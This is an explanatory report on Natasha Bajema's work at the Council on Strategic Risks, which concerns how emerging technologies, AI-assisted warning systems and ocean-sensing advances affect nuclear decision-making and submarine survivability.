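# Natasha Bajema's Work on Emerging Technology and Nuclear Risk at the Council on Strategic Risks

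## Bajema, the Council and the problem of nuclear decisions

Natasha Bajema is an American specialist in nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which include chemical and biological weapons. In the early 2020s she directed the Converging Risks Lab, a research programme of the Council on Strategic Risks in Washington. Part of her work there dealt with how emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs) affect decisions about nuclear weapons. EDTs are new technologies with military uses, such as AI, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and drones. Very few people can order a nuclear strike. They may have only minutes to decide, and nearly everything they know in that time reaches them through sensors, networks and other people. A change in the sensors and networks may therefore change the decision, even if the leader, the weapons and the war plan stay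 the same.

### The Council and its Lab

The Council is a nonprofit, non-partisan security policy institute. Its co-founders, Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell, led it until January 2020, when Christine Parthemore became chief executive (*Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks*, Center for Climate and Security, 2020). Parthemore had earlier advised the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, an office where Bajema also served. In 2021, the Council had three parts: the Center for Climate and Security, which treated climate change as a security problem; the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, which also covered biological risks; and the Converging Risks Lab (Center for Climate and Security, 2021).

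The Council's premise is that large security risks "intersect and exacerbate one another", and the Lab works on cases that span several specialities. A drought that pushed two nuclear-armed neighbours into a quarrel over water would be a "converging" risk in this sense. A hydrologist and a missile analyst could each describe half of it correctly without seeing the danger.

In *Navigating the Complex Intersections of Diverse Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bajema and Rezzonico (2021) examined the links between ecological disruption, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. They argued that existing multilateral bodies were not designed to adapt to new risks within their own fields, let alone to risks that cross several fields. The Lab also housed a programme on ecological security, whose incoming head told readers of the Center for Climate and Security that comprehensive analysis of the subject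 was "surprisingly sparse". Nuclear decisions were therefore one of several subjects studied at the Lab. According to her later biography at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in Monterey, California, Bajema's other projects at the Lab examined how nuclear power, security and climate change intersect, and the long-term effects of using nuclear weapons.

### Bajema's career

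Bajema earned a master's degree in Monterey, at what is now the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, and a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Natasha Bajema* (2021) lists among her early jobs a junior political post in the UN's disarmament department and a position at New York University supporting the research staff of a UN panel on global threats.

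Bajema was still working on her doctorate when she took a job at the National Defense University (NDU), where the Department of Defense educates senior officers and officials. She ran the Program for Emerging Leaders at the university's Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction. By October 2018, when she wrote about new technologies and weapons of mass destruction in *WMD in the Digital Age* (Bajema, 2018), she was a Senior Research Fellow there. NDU also sent her on long assignments elsewhere. She spent three years at the Pentagon, according to AllAuthor's *Natasha Bajema*, and also worked at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American warheads and for much of the government's work against nuclear proliferation. The biographies don't give the years of either assignment.

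Bajema quit NDU in 2019, according to Spark's *On a Nuclear Trail* (2022), a profile in her old university's magazine. She seems to have stayed into the autumn. In *Interview with Jon Wolfsthal*, an episode of her podcast, she discussed an article published on 18 October that year and still added a disclaimer that her views were not those of NDU.

She joined the Council sometime in the next year and a half. The defence news site Defense One described her as a Senior Fellow there when it published her article on Chinese disinformation about the coronavirus. That suggests she arrived in 2020 or soon after and became director later. A Lifeboat Foundation biography dated 14 May 2021 lists her as director, and she still held the post in March 2022, when Spark interviewed her. At the time, she was also touring nuclear weapons sites in a camper and spending her savings on a YouTube series about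 them.

These sources show only that Bajema's directorship ended between March 2022 and December 2024. In April 2023 the Council announced staff changes in *CSR Announces New Staff, Internal Moves* (2023), published by the Center for Climate and Security. Yong-Bee Lim became the Lab's deputy director and Lily Boland joined to lead analysis of the long-term consequences of nuclear use, but the announcement does not name the director. By December 2024 Bajema was at CNS, where she is a senior research associate and co-edits the *Nonproliferation Review*. Caroline Baxter, who now holds the post, was a Pentagon official until 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

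### What she wrote, and when

The dates matter for deciding how much of her thinking belongs to the Council.

- July 2018, before the Council: *The Digitization of Biology*, a paper on new biological risks and how to govern them, which she wrote with Diane DiEuliis and others for NDU's Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction.
- October 2018, before the Council: *WMD in the Digital Age*, also for NDU.
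- By May 2021: the novel *Rescind Order*.
- 2021, at the Council: the paper with Andrea Rezzonico on intersecting catastrophic risks.
- July 2022, probably still at the Council: an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, on AI and submarine stealth, which the blog post Eponymous Pickle's *Will AI Remove Submarine Stealth?* (2022) excerpted on 19 July.
- December 2024, after the Council: Bajema (2024), in *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth*, returned to submarines for *Foreign Policy*.

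Bajema's work at the Council also included a handbook on nuclear decisions and technological complexity. *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on the same problem by the European Leadership Network, a group of past and present European leaders. At the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), Bajema has moved towards generative AI. The center's *Natasha Bajema Articles* includes a paper urging diplomats and policymakers to learn how generative AI works.

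Her NDU writing was largely about who might acquire weapons of mass destruction, whereas a project on nuclear decision-making has to address governments that have had nuclear weapons for decades. *WMD in the Digital Age* opens with an imagined headline about terrorists who release a biological weapon over a stadium from a swarm of drones. Bajema then described three trends, which she called digitization, convergence and democratization. Together, she argued, they lower the barriers to developing and using weapons of mass destruction and make the activity harder to detect.

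Bajema had begun to develop that second concern before she joined the Council. In the autumn of 2019, she said in her podcast episode *Interview with Jeffrey Smith and Zachary Fryer-Biggs* that she was writing a scholarly paper on AI and weapons of mass destruction. In the episode notes, she described "the acceleration of war and shortening of decision-making timeframes" as a key part of the setting for nuclear weapons. She was also struck by an August 2019 article in which two deterrence specialists suggested that the United States might need to automate its early warning and command systems. It reminded her of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, and in response she announced a stage musical called *American Doomsday*.

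*Rescind Order*, also published outside the academic journals, is a technothriller about the risk that future AI poses for nuclear war. It was in print by May 2021, before most of Bajema's Council writing on the subject. It is evidence of what worried her early on, but as fiction it is not evidence that the danger is real.

### How a leader decides

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) cite an estimate that NC3 in the United States comprises more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems spread across the armed services, much of it Cold War equipment. NC3 is used to monitor the situation,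 plan, support decisions, direct the forces, and manage them, including keeping them ready day to day.

The sequence starts with detection. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later track the missile in flight. Aircraft also carry sensors. Any of these systems can produce a signal that has an innocent cause.

Assessment means finding out which kind it is. Officers and computers combine the readings from different sensors with intelligence reports, check whether they agree, and estimate where the missile is heading. Mistakes at this stage can be fatal, and so can passing them up the chain of command too quickly. In September 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. Chatham House, the London policy institute, concludes that measures to reduce risk should focus as much on duty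 officers as on presidents, because a misunderstanding can begin several levels below the leader.

On paper, consultation follows assessment, but in practice the two overlap. Annie Jacobsen, a journalist who interviewed former officials and weapons scientists for her book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that advisers warn the president while the command centres are still confirming the warning and working out the trajectory. The president may therefore be weighing a response to an attack that nobody has fully verified.

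Jacobsen puts the time left to decide at six minutes, and in Conversations with Tyler's *Are 12,000 nukes safer than zero?* she traced that figure to Ronald Reagan's memoir. The memoir is good evidence of how the problem looked to a president, but weaker evidence for a general rule. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive and a missile from a submarine near the coast much less, and detection, confirmation and the launch order must all fit within that time. Jacobsen openly criticizes the arrangement. Still, in *Nuclear War*, a review for the CIA's own journal, the retired CIA officer Ard (2024) found her book useful on the institutions and procedures involved. Six minutes is best read as an order of magnitude for a surprise attack. Leaders would have far longer to think in a crisis that built up over weeks, at least until someone fired.

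In the United States, the president alone then decides how to respond. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia also has a single decision-maker, while in India and Pakistan collective bodies led by their prime ministers control the weapons. A US president can wait, but doing so risks losing missiles. As Bajema explained in her podcast notes, the roughly 400 American land-based missiles sit in silos that an enemy would try to destroy early, so a president who believes the warning is under the same pressure to use them or lose them whether the warning is real or false.

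The prospect of a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack, relieves this pressure. Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) carry long-range nuclear missiles and rely on staying hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, notes that they are widely regarded as secure second-strike forces. A president who trusts the submarines can wait until after an attack to respond. If both sides can do that, neither gains much by firing first. Strategists call this strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to enter an arms race.

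Finally, the order has to reach the crews, who need proof that it came from the president. The communications must work while an enemy is jamming or destroying them, and they must also be able to carry an order to stop. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, gave that ability the same importance as knowing when to shoot and knowing that an order is authentic.

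### Where the machines come in

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in the early stages of this sequence, for warning and decision support, and secondarily for targeting. AI could compare sensor readings faster than people can, tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. In 2025 Cotton told Congress that AI was central to modernising NC3 and that humans would make the final decision on nuclear use.

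This safeguard, usually called a human in the loop, requires a person to make or approve a decision that a machine informs or carries out. Governments find its simplest form easy to endorse. The United States and China have agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, though ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats the agreement as only a starting point. The idea of automating the launch itself has also persisted since Bajema compared it to *Dr. Strangelove*. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses an article by Schwartz and Horowitz on how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible.

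A ban on machines that launch weapons doesn't cover most of the steps before a launch. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association highlighted a recent book on AI and deterrence for its point that handing decisions to machines is "not a binary choice but rather a continuum". Software can filter the satellite data, score the likelihood of an attack, rank the options and draft the briefing, and a president can then approve one of those options in person. That satisfies the requirement, but several machines have shaped the choice before the president hears of it, and the president has little time in six minutes to ask how.

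## How several technologies together can distort a nuclear decision

Software that filters warning data would be only one of the technologies affecting a president's decision in those six minutes. An adversary might also be jamming satellites, firing missiles that radar detects late and circulating fake video of the leaders involved. Researchers have mostly studied these technologies one at a time. In 2020 the European Leadership Network and several partners began a project on "technological complexity", their term for the combined effect of many fast-changing technologies on a decision, which researchers can miss by studying each one alone.

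The project had four strands, according to the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reviewed the expert literature. The network and the Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm, presented a crisis scenario to former officials. The Council led the strand on methods, studying how technological complexity would affect decision-makers and what might help them cope. The Arms Control Association led a strand on arms control and other ways to limit the risks. The German foreign ministry and several foundations paid for the project.

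The Council's main product seems to have been *A Handbook for Nuclear Decision-making and Risk Reduction in an Era of Technological Complexity*, apparently by Bajema and John Gower and dated December 2022. Five searches turned up no copy of it and nothing to confirm the title, authors or date. Joint authorship is plausible, since CNS credits Bajema with leading Council projects on emerging technologies and nuclear decisions, and Gower, formerly the senior officer for nuclear matters on Britain's defence staff, took part in the network's workshop. Without the text, this report cannot fairly describe the handbook's method or recommendations. It also has no basis for crediting Bajema with the arguments below, which come from her project partners and the research they drew on.

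### Where the distortion enters

The most familiar worry is that fast missiles, drone swarms and attacks on satellites can all shorten the time between the first sign of an attack and the last moment to respond. Hypersonic weapons fly at least five times the speed of sound. *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a Livermore study for the network, points out that many ordinary ballistic missiles do too. But the newer weapons can also manoeuvre. They may evade early warning, and the defender can't predict exactly where they will land, so leaders lose minutes of detection and assessment even if the flight is no quicker.

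A government that expects to have too little time to respond to an attack may change its nuclear posture long before any crisis. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (Roberts 2021), a literature review from Livermore, quotes a study of hypersonic missiles by Speier and colleagues that lists the options. The government could let lower-ranking commanders order a strike, which makes accidental war more likely, or scatter its weapons, which makes them easier to steal. It could also launch on warning, or plan to strike first in a crisis.

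The argument about time is strongest for a surprise attack. Durkalec and colleagues think a nuclear war is more likely to grow out of a regional conventional war, in which tension may rise gradually and leaders can confer. Commanders have conferred even when they had very little time. When a string of technical errors in the late 1970s gave the American military false signs of a large surprise attack, officers still held a series of conferences to decide what to do.

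More information doesn't necessarily make up for lost time. Hersman and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, treat "information complexity" as a separate route to escalation. Sensors deliver more data, faster and of more kinds, but it may be unclear whether the data are accurate. Durkalec and colleagues add that the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the leader's own staff may each run different tools on different data and reach contradictory findings. Leaders could then be unable to decide. They could also be confident and wrong, since an attack on NC3 might create false alarms or hide a real threat, as Bianco and Paul (2024) note in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, part of the network's follow-on project.

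On the other hand, better sensors can settle doubts. Another European Leadership Network report groups technologies by their effect and puts AI-assisted surveillance and small observation satellites under the heading "Illuminate". It treats them as an opportunity to steady a crisis because they give leaders fuller, more accurate data. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because whether extra data helps or harms depends on whether anyone can check it in time.

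Leaders will want help sorting the data, and AI tools that score warnings and rank options are an obvious choice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Durkalec and colleagues see considerable potential for it because digital tools look authoritative and objective, while even the experts who built an algorithm may struggle to explain a particular result. James Johnson, whom Roberts quotes, worries less about biased output than about "the temptation to act with confidence and certainty" in situations that call for caution.

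Human and machine errors may also make each other worse. In a 2026 European Leadership Network account of a workshop on human and machine bias, Ganna Pogrebna and Rishi Paul concluded that human judgment and AI can interact in ways that reinforce risk. An officer who already expects an attack has little reason to question an AI tool's warning of one.

Leaders may equally ignore the machine's advice. Durkalec and colleagues expect leaders' trust in the machine to depend heavily on how it performed earlier in the conflict. If it had already been wrong once, leaders might not believe it when it was right. Durkalec and colleagues leave open whether leaders would follow its advice or their gut feeling.

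Entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems, can distort a nuclear decision even without false data or AI. Some satellites and communication links serve both kinds of forces. In a 2018 article that Roberts quotes, James Acton argued that in a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides could have strong incentives to attack such systems. The attacker would want to weaken its opponent's conventional campaign, but the opponent would see its nuclear command system failing and might conclude that the attacker was trying to disarm it or kill its leaders. Bianco and Paul warn that a state in this position might fire before it lost the ability to do so. That would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended.

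Durkalec and colleagues describe a smaller case in which one side runs cyber operations against the other's NC3 and temporarily blinds its satellites while holding a nuclear exercise. The target might think this was preparation for a nuclear attack. They think this misreading is more likely if the two governments already distrust each other and other signs, which may be mistaken, also suggest an attack. The damage could also discourage a leader from ordering a limited nuclear strike, because a leader who can no longer communicate reliably with the nuclear forces may doubt that it would work.

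### One alarm, two alarms

Each of these problems can arise without a combination of new technologies, but they are worth studying together because one problem can disable the safeguard against another. For instance, cross-checking protects against a bad sensor only if the check is independent and someone has time to make it.

The following example and its figures were invented for this report. Suppose that, before any warning, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 1,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases where there is no attack. In 100,000 cases there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give a false alarm in 999 of the 99,900 cases without an attack. Even with a sensor this accurate, only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be genuine.

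If a second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, also raises the alarm, the chance of an attack rises sharply. The second sensor would go off for about 98 of the 99 genuine alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so the chance becomes 98 in 108, or about 91%. An officer would be right to take the second alarm extremely seriously.

But suppose malware has corrupted a data feed that both displays use. The second alarm then goes off whenever the first does, in all 99 genuine cases and all 999 false ones, so it adds no information and the chance of an attack is still about 9%. An officer who assumes that the sensors are independent will put the chance at 91%, and a program built on that assumption will calculate the same figure.

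Even partial dependence between two sensors removes much of the value of the second as confirmation. If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the two share some software, the chance that a warning from both was real would be only about 16%.

Specialists could examine each part of this scenario and find little wrong. The engineers might have the error rates right, and the cyber team might be right that only one feed was vulnerable. Someone with an afternoon to investigate could trace both alarms back to their source, but this would probably not be possible in three minutes with a screen that shows only a final probability.

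*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says formal risk analysis is valuable partly because it makes people write down their assumptions, including how different paths and outcomes depend on one another. In the example, that dependence accounts for the difference between 9% and 91%.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If a war were already going badly and that chance were 1 in 20, a single alarm from the same sensor would raise it to about 84%. A better sensor would not supply the starting figure, which leaders would get largely from their reading of the other side's politics and intentions.

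### What the former officials said

The network tested the idea with people who had held relevant posts. *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021) describes a workshop held over Zoom on 15 January 2021. The organisers asked participants to imagine advising a nuclear-armed, Western-style democracy under attack by a nuclear-armed autocracy. The Oracle Partnership had searched patent databases and product announcements from the previous five years for trends in six technologies: drones, space threats, cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology. It combined these trends into an explicit worst case.

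The sample storyline, which ends with the words "Complexity has defeated us," begins when an unknown group causes a satellite collision and the debris destroys much of the world's space capability. Governments launch largely unproven drones to replace the lost sensors, and the drones produce so much data that governments have to rely on AI to sort it. Malware then corrupts the AI. Some drones lose their links and begin to act on their own, perhaps against each other. By the time the leaders decide that they must talk to their opponents, there are several convincing deepfake versions of each opponent.

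Participants agreed that a growing number of technologies would make it harder to process information under time pressure. One called the number of decisions that leaders face in so short a time "stunning". Participants also discussed what a government should do if ten Khrushchevs appeared on screen, each saying something different. Some thought a misreading or miscalculation, probably during a conventional war, was a greater danger than a deliberate strategic attack. They singled out shorter-range and low-yield weapons, which have different criteria for use and may be harder to shield from the new technologies.

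Their remedies were fairly traditional. They wanted to keep a human in the loop, but recognised that unaided people can't match the speed of machines in a cyber attack, for example. They wanted leaders to be able to reach one another directly, and the editors mentioned CATALINK, a proposed communications system designed to keep working in a crisis. They recommended starting from specific ways a leader might misread events and working backwards to find measures against each.

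It is unclear how many people took part. The network's project page gives the number as 20 former senior practitioners, among them NATO secretaries general. The workshop report names nine decision-makers and nine organisers. The decision-makers include a former supreme commander of NATO forces in Europe, a former Italian defence minister, a former White House official and Gower, but no former secretary general. At least two of the nine held think-tank posts at the time. The report introduces the list with the word "included", so there may have been others. Eight of the nine came from NATO countries and the other was Russian.

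The European Leadership Network also says that the process "validated assumptions" about added uncertainty, shorter decision times and unforeseen risks. This overstates the result, because the organisers wrote those features into the scenario and then asked which combinations of technologies could make a wrong decision more likely. They also discussed benefits. But judging a scenario plausible doesn't test how likely it is, or whether the same leaders would have decided better with fewer of these technologies.

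The workshop was better suited to finding out what experienced people would notice, distrust and ask for. Roberts had complained that most of the literature came from outside government and lacked the view of the officials who would make the decisions, and the workshop supplied some of that view. The European Leadership Network's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* came out of a similar workshop that the network ran with younger experts in September 2021.

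### The case from Livermore

The Livermore researchers, who were partners in the project, supplied the best arguments against its more pessimistic conclusions. Their review drew on 75 English-language sources available by the end of 2020. Roberts acknowledges that this was a selection, as one scholar's catalogue of the field had almost 300 entries. The team chose enough sources to show the main patterns and disputes. It sorted the claims by phase (peacetime, crisis and war) and by what the technologies might affect, such as the value of striking first or the ability to consult. When it found nothing published on a question, it sometimes used arguments from its own workshops.

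Nearly every claim had an opposing one. Some authors argued that new technologies make striking first more attractive by improving targeting. Others argued that forces will survive better, or that nobody can escape retaliation anyway. Entangled systems may raise the risk of nuclear use, while a wider choice of non-nuclear responses may lower it. Roberts thought such disputes would be hard to settle, given "the absence of a lot of real data".

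His more specific objection was that stories like the one in the workshop assume many technologies mature at almost the same time, when they develop at different rates. Combining their timelines makes the complexity look nearly unmanageable. He was equally critical of the optimistic story, in which growing danger persuades the major powers to hold back. He argued that none of them could risk leaving itself exposed by ceasing to compete. He concluded that new technologies would probably magnify existing instability in a crisis but have only a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold. As of early 2021, he saw nothing likely to eliminate an enemy's ability to retaliate.

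A year later, Durkalec and colleagues extended this question by following a conflict through five decisions: whether to send nuclear signals, whether to use a nuclear weapon first, how to answer a limited strike, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to launch an all-out war. For each decision, they asked how combinations of technologies expected in 2025–2030 might change the leader's understanding and choices.

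The same combination of technologies could encourage nuclear use at one point in a war and limit it at another. Suppose a country has AI that locates targets, accurate hypersonic missiles with low-yield warheads, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons that can disrupt the enemy's defences. Early in a war, these might tempt its leader to use a nuclear weapon first, since a limited strike would look more likely to succeed. If the enemy had already used one, the same technologies might allow the leader to reply with a smaller strike than would otherwise be possible.

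Technology can also help leaders avoid nuclear use altogether. A leader considering a nuclear strike might be able to achieve the same military effect by combining cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles. Dense air and missile defences might convince an attacker that a very limited nuclear strike would fail, though the attacker could respond by planning a bigger one. Some of these tools won't last, since a cyber weapon may work only once and the sensors that an AI system depends on may be gone after a week of fighting.

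Durkalec and colleagues argue more broadly that leaders "rarely make decisions based exclusively on technological factors". A leader facing defeat will also think about political survival, allies, public anger and revenge, which may matter more than anything on a screen. Bianco and Paul accept in their later report that such factors may continue to dominate in some cases. The two reports differ slightly on the effect of combining technologies. Bianco and Paul say the combined effects *exceed* the sum of the parts, whereas Durkalec and colleagues say only that the whole is *different* from that sum. The second claim is easier to defend, because effects can cancel out as well as compound, and it is enough to justify studying the technologies together.

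Durkalec and colleagues therefore recommended that governments look for both dangerous and helpful combinations of technologies when they review their nuclear forces, use the new systems in nuclear exercises, and make sure that leaders can still consult and gather information when some of those systems fail. Most of this requires no agreement with a rival. They thought a comprehensive international programme would not be achievable for some time, since states have usually agreed to limit a technology only after it had spread.

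All of this evidence is some form of expert judgment. The National Academies committee considers such judgment quick and useful for immediate problems but prone to bias and groupthink, with too few experts to cover the full range of outcomes. Experts can establish that a path to disaster is coherent, and good experts will spot a missing step, but they can't work out from this how probable the path is. The Livermore review suggests that they disagree even on the direction of many effects.

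Roberts proposed testing the rival claims in debates and war games. The network has since turned to simulation. Pogrebna and colleagues want to build "digital twins", continuously updated virtual models of nuclear decision-making in which officials could simulate a crisis and stress-test NC3. Such a model could show how a decision changes when two alarms rely on the same data feed, but its builders would still have to enter a figure for how often that happens.

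## Whether AI will expose missile submarines

A president's option of waiting out an ambiguous alarm depends on submarines staying hidden. In *Will AI Steal Submarines' Stealth?*, which went online in July and ran in the September issue of IEEE Spectrum (2022), Bajema asked whether AI might take that option away. She concluded that it might, though not soon.

Modern nuclear-powered submarines are extremely hard to find. Newer sensors can detect traces other than sound, but each has serious weaknesses. Bajema suggested that AI might make these sensors useful by combining their data. She cited a study by Roger Bradbury and eight colleagues at the Australian National University suggesting that submarines might lose their ability to hide as early as 2050. She estimated that a submarine that entered service in 2022 should still be sailing in 2082.

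According to the online subtitle, which Eponymous Pickle reproduced, better detection would "perhaps doom mutually assured destruction". The printed version has "perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence", which is closer to the article's argument.

Bajema is the article's only author, but the magazine's contributor note places her at the National Defense University and doesn't mention the Council. The note was probably out of date, since she was already directing the Lab that March, according to Spark. She most likely wrote the article while at the Council, but it doesn't present its argument as the Council's. Much of the article covers disagreements among specialists, including Gower, who had taken part in the European Leadership Network's workshop.

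In her December 2024 article, a joint project of *Foreign Policy* and *IEEE Spectrum*, Bajema kept the 2050 date and the Australian study but now asked whether AUKUS, the pact under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered attack submarines from the United States and Britain, made sense if the oceans were becoming transparent. She almost dropped the argument about nuclear escalation and gave much more space to ways to defeat detection. She was also bolder about AI. In 2022 she had listed obstacles to using it, but in 2024 she wrote, without citing a test, that AI systems "can easily spot subtle anomalies in the ocean". She also reported that many experts were unconcerned.

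### From a trace to a target

Sound is the most important trace because it travels much further through seawater than light or radar waves. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery and propellers without revealing the searcher. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Designers respond by isolating machinery from the hull, covering the hull with rubberised tiles that absorb sonar, and replacing propellers with quieter pump-jets. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear-powered submarines now have such difficulty detecting each other that they occasionally collide. But quieting may be near its limit. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Bajema that further noise reductions might be possible but would be prohibitively expensive.

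Climate change could sharply reduce sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to modelling by NATO scientists reported in EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*. Warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers.

A submarine leaves other traces too:

- **Wake.** A moving submarine slightly disturbs the surface above it, and radar on aircraft or satellites might detect the pattern. Pump-jets reduce the turbulence.
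- **Magnetism.** A metal hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Detectors must be underwater or fly low, and they struggle to distinguish a submarine from natural variation. Navies demagnetise their hulls.
- **Heat.** Infrared sensors look for warmth from the vessel. Heat exchangers and cooling systems reduce it.
- **Reflected light.** Lidar, which measures reflected laser pulses, can find a submarine near the surface. The submarine can dive deeper.

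A navy also has to get its sensors close enough. Gower pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that seabed sensors need sites free of fishing and earthquakes, yet near enough to a base to send back data. Drones can move, and some now run for two weeks between charges, but Gower thought they were the innovation least likely to make a difference because they are noisy and transmit data very slowly over short distances. He expected more from commercial satellites, which photograph the same places several times a day.

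China is trying to combine such systems. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a planned five-layer network from the seabed to space. Singer had told Bajema in 2024 that no country can afford to cover the whole ocean, so submarines can use the gaps. An opponent could also hack the network, feed it false signals or destroy its sensors.

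Engineers would train a machine-learning program on huge quantities of satellite and underwater readings until it had a detailed model of the ocean under normal conditions. The program would then compare new readings with that model and flag anything unusual. In 2022 Bajema thought doing this in real time would take far more computing power than was available.

Stefanick stresses the trade-off between catching more submarines and raising more false alarms, and more computing doesn't remove it. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into 300,000 squares and uses a program to check each square once a day. The area contains ten submarines, and the program finds nine. If it also wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand, it will produce about 300 false contacts a day, and only 3% of all contacts will be real.

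Submarine operators can make detection harder. Scott Minium, a former American submarine commander, suggested to Bajema that submarines could make their sonar sound like whales, since an algorithm has to know what it is looking for. This would work best against a program that matches sounds to known submarines, and less well against the anomaly search Bajema described in 2022, which can flag an object without identifying it. But such a search also flags more harmless objects, and decoy drones would add to them. An enemy might also corrupt the training data, though Clark thought this would probably require physical access.

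A contact shows only where a submarine was a moment ago. Finabel (2026) describes how analysts simulate many possible paths from that point, give each a probability and revise the probabilities as new signals arrive. Without new signals, the search area for a submarine travelling at 10 knots grows to about 30 square kilometres after ten minutes and nearly 39,000 after six hours. This is why Gower said that a submarine located in real time would be very hard to find again ten minutes later. A hunter must detect the submarine repeatedly or follow it, while the submarine can turn, release decoys or lead its pursuer towards friendly forces. Even with a good track, attacking a target at great depth is difficult, as CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* notes.

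### Attack submarines are a different problem

Attack submarines hunt ships and other submarines and strike targets on land, so they often have to go where the enemy's sensors are. An SSBN only has to stay hidden within missile range of its targets. The Australian boats in Bajema's 2024 article will be attack submarines. If China learned to find them in the shallow South China Sea, that would be a serious military problem for the AUKUS countries, but it would be little evidence that China could find an American SSBN in the open Pacific.

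American SSBNs have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, and according to Stefanick they mostly patrol without escorts. Russian and Chinese SSBNs are easier to detect and their bases are close to American allies, so they stay in "bastions", home waters defended by aircraft, ships and attack submarines. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists said in IEEE Spectrum that more transparent oceans would not affect all countries equally, and might make no meaningful difference to American submarines.

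Attack submarines matter to the nuclear balance mainly because they can hunt SSBNs. To do so, an AUKUS submarine would have to start trailing a Chinese SSBN as it left port, but George Moore of CNS told Bajema that "we just don't have the numbers to do this anymore". Stefanick counted 96 US nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

Stefanick also argues that new sensors will do more to protect SSBNs than to expose them. A country can install and maintain sensors more easily in its own waters than off a distant enemy's coast, and can use them to detect submarines hunting its SSBNs. He expects SSBNs to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

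### From detection to a first strike

The case that detection could lead to nuclear war has four steps:

1. Deterrence rests on a second strike.
2. Submarines are the most survivable part of the forces that would deliver it.
3. Better detection makes submarines vulnerable, or makes leaders fear that they are.
4. In a crisis, that fear rewards striking early or dispersing forces.

The claim about second strikes is widely accepted, although an enemy might prevent one by attacking the submarines' communications instead of looking for them.

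The claim that submarines are the most survivable nuclear forces is strong for the United States, which keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does. It is much weaker for China, whose submarines Bajema called "noisy and easily detected" in 2024. China has therefore operated missile submarines that a rival might find for years, and this has not led to a nuclear strike. China's situation may change, since Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US commission that the country was partway through a huge undersea expansion.

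Making missile submarines vulnerable is harder than the phrase "transparent oceans" implies. An attacker that wants to escape retaliation has to find nearly every submarine at about the same time. If it had an independent 90% chance of tracking each of ten submarines, it would have only a 35% chance of tracking them all. One breakthrough might expose the whole fleet at once and greatly improve those odds, but the attacker would have to risk its own survival on that happening.

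States can fear that their submarines are exposed even when no rival can find them. Jeffrey Lewis of CNS warned in IEEE Spectrum about how heavily nuclear states rely on essentially invulnerable forces, and Bajema added that the mere perception of a loss of stealth could undermine strategic stability. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes earlier bouts of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s and calls the worry partly unfalsifiable. A government can't easily prove that its rival has no secret detection method. The Guardian reports a "drumbeat of declarations" about detection breakthroughs, most of them from China and many speculative.

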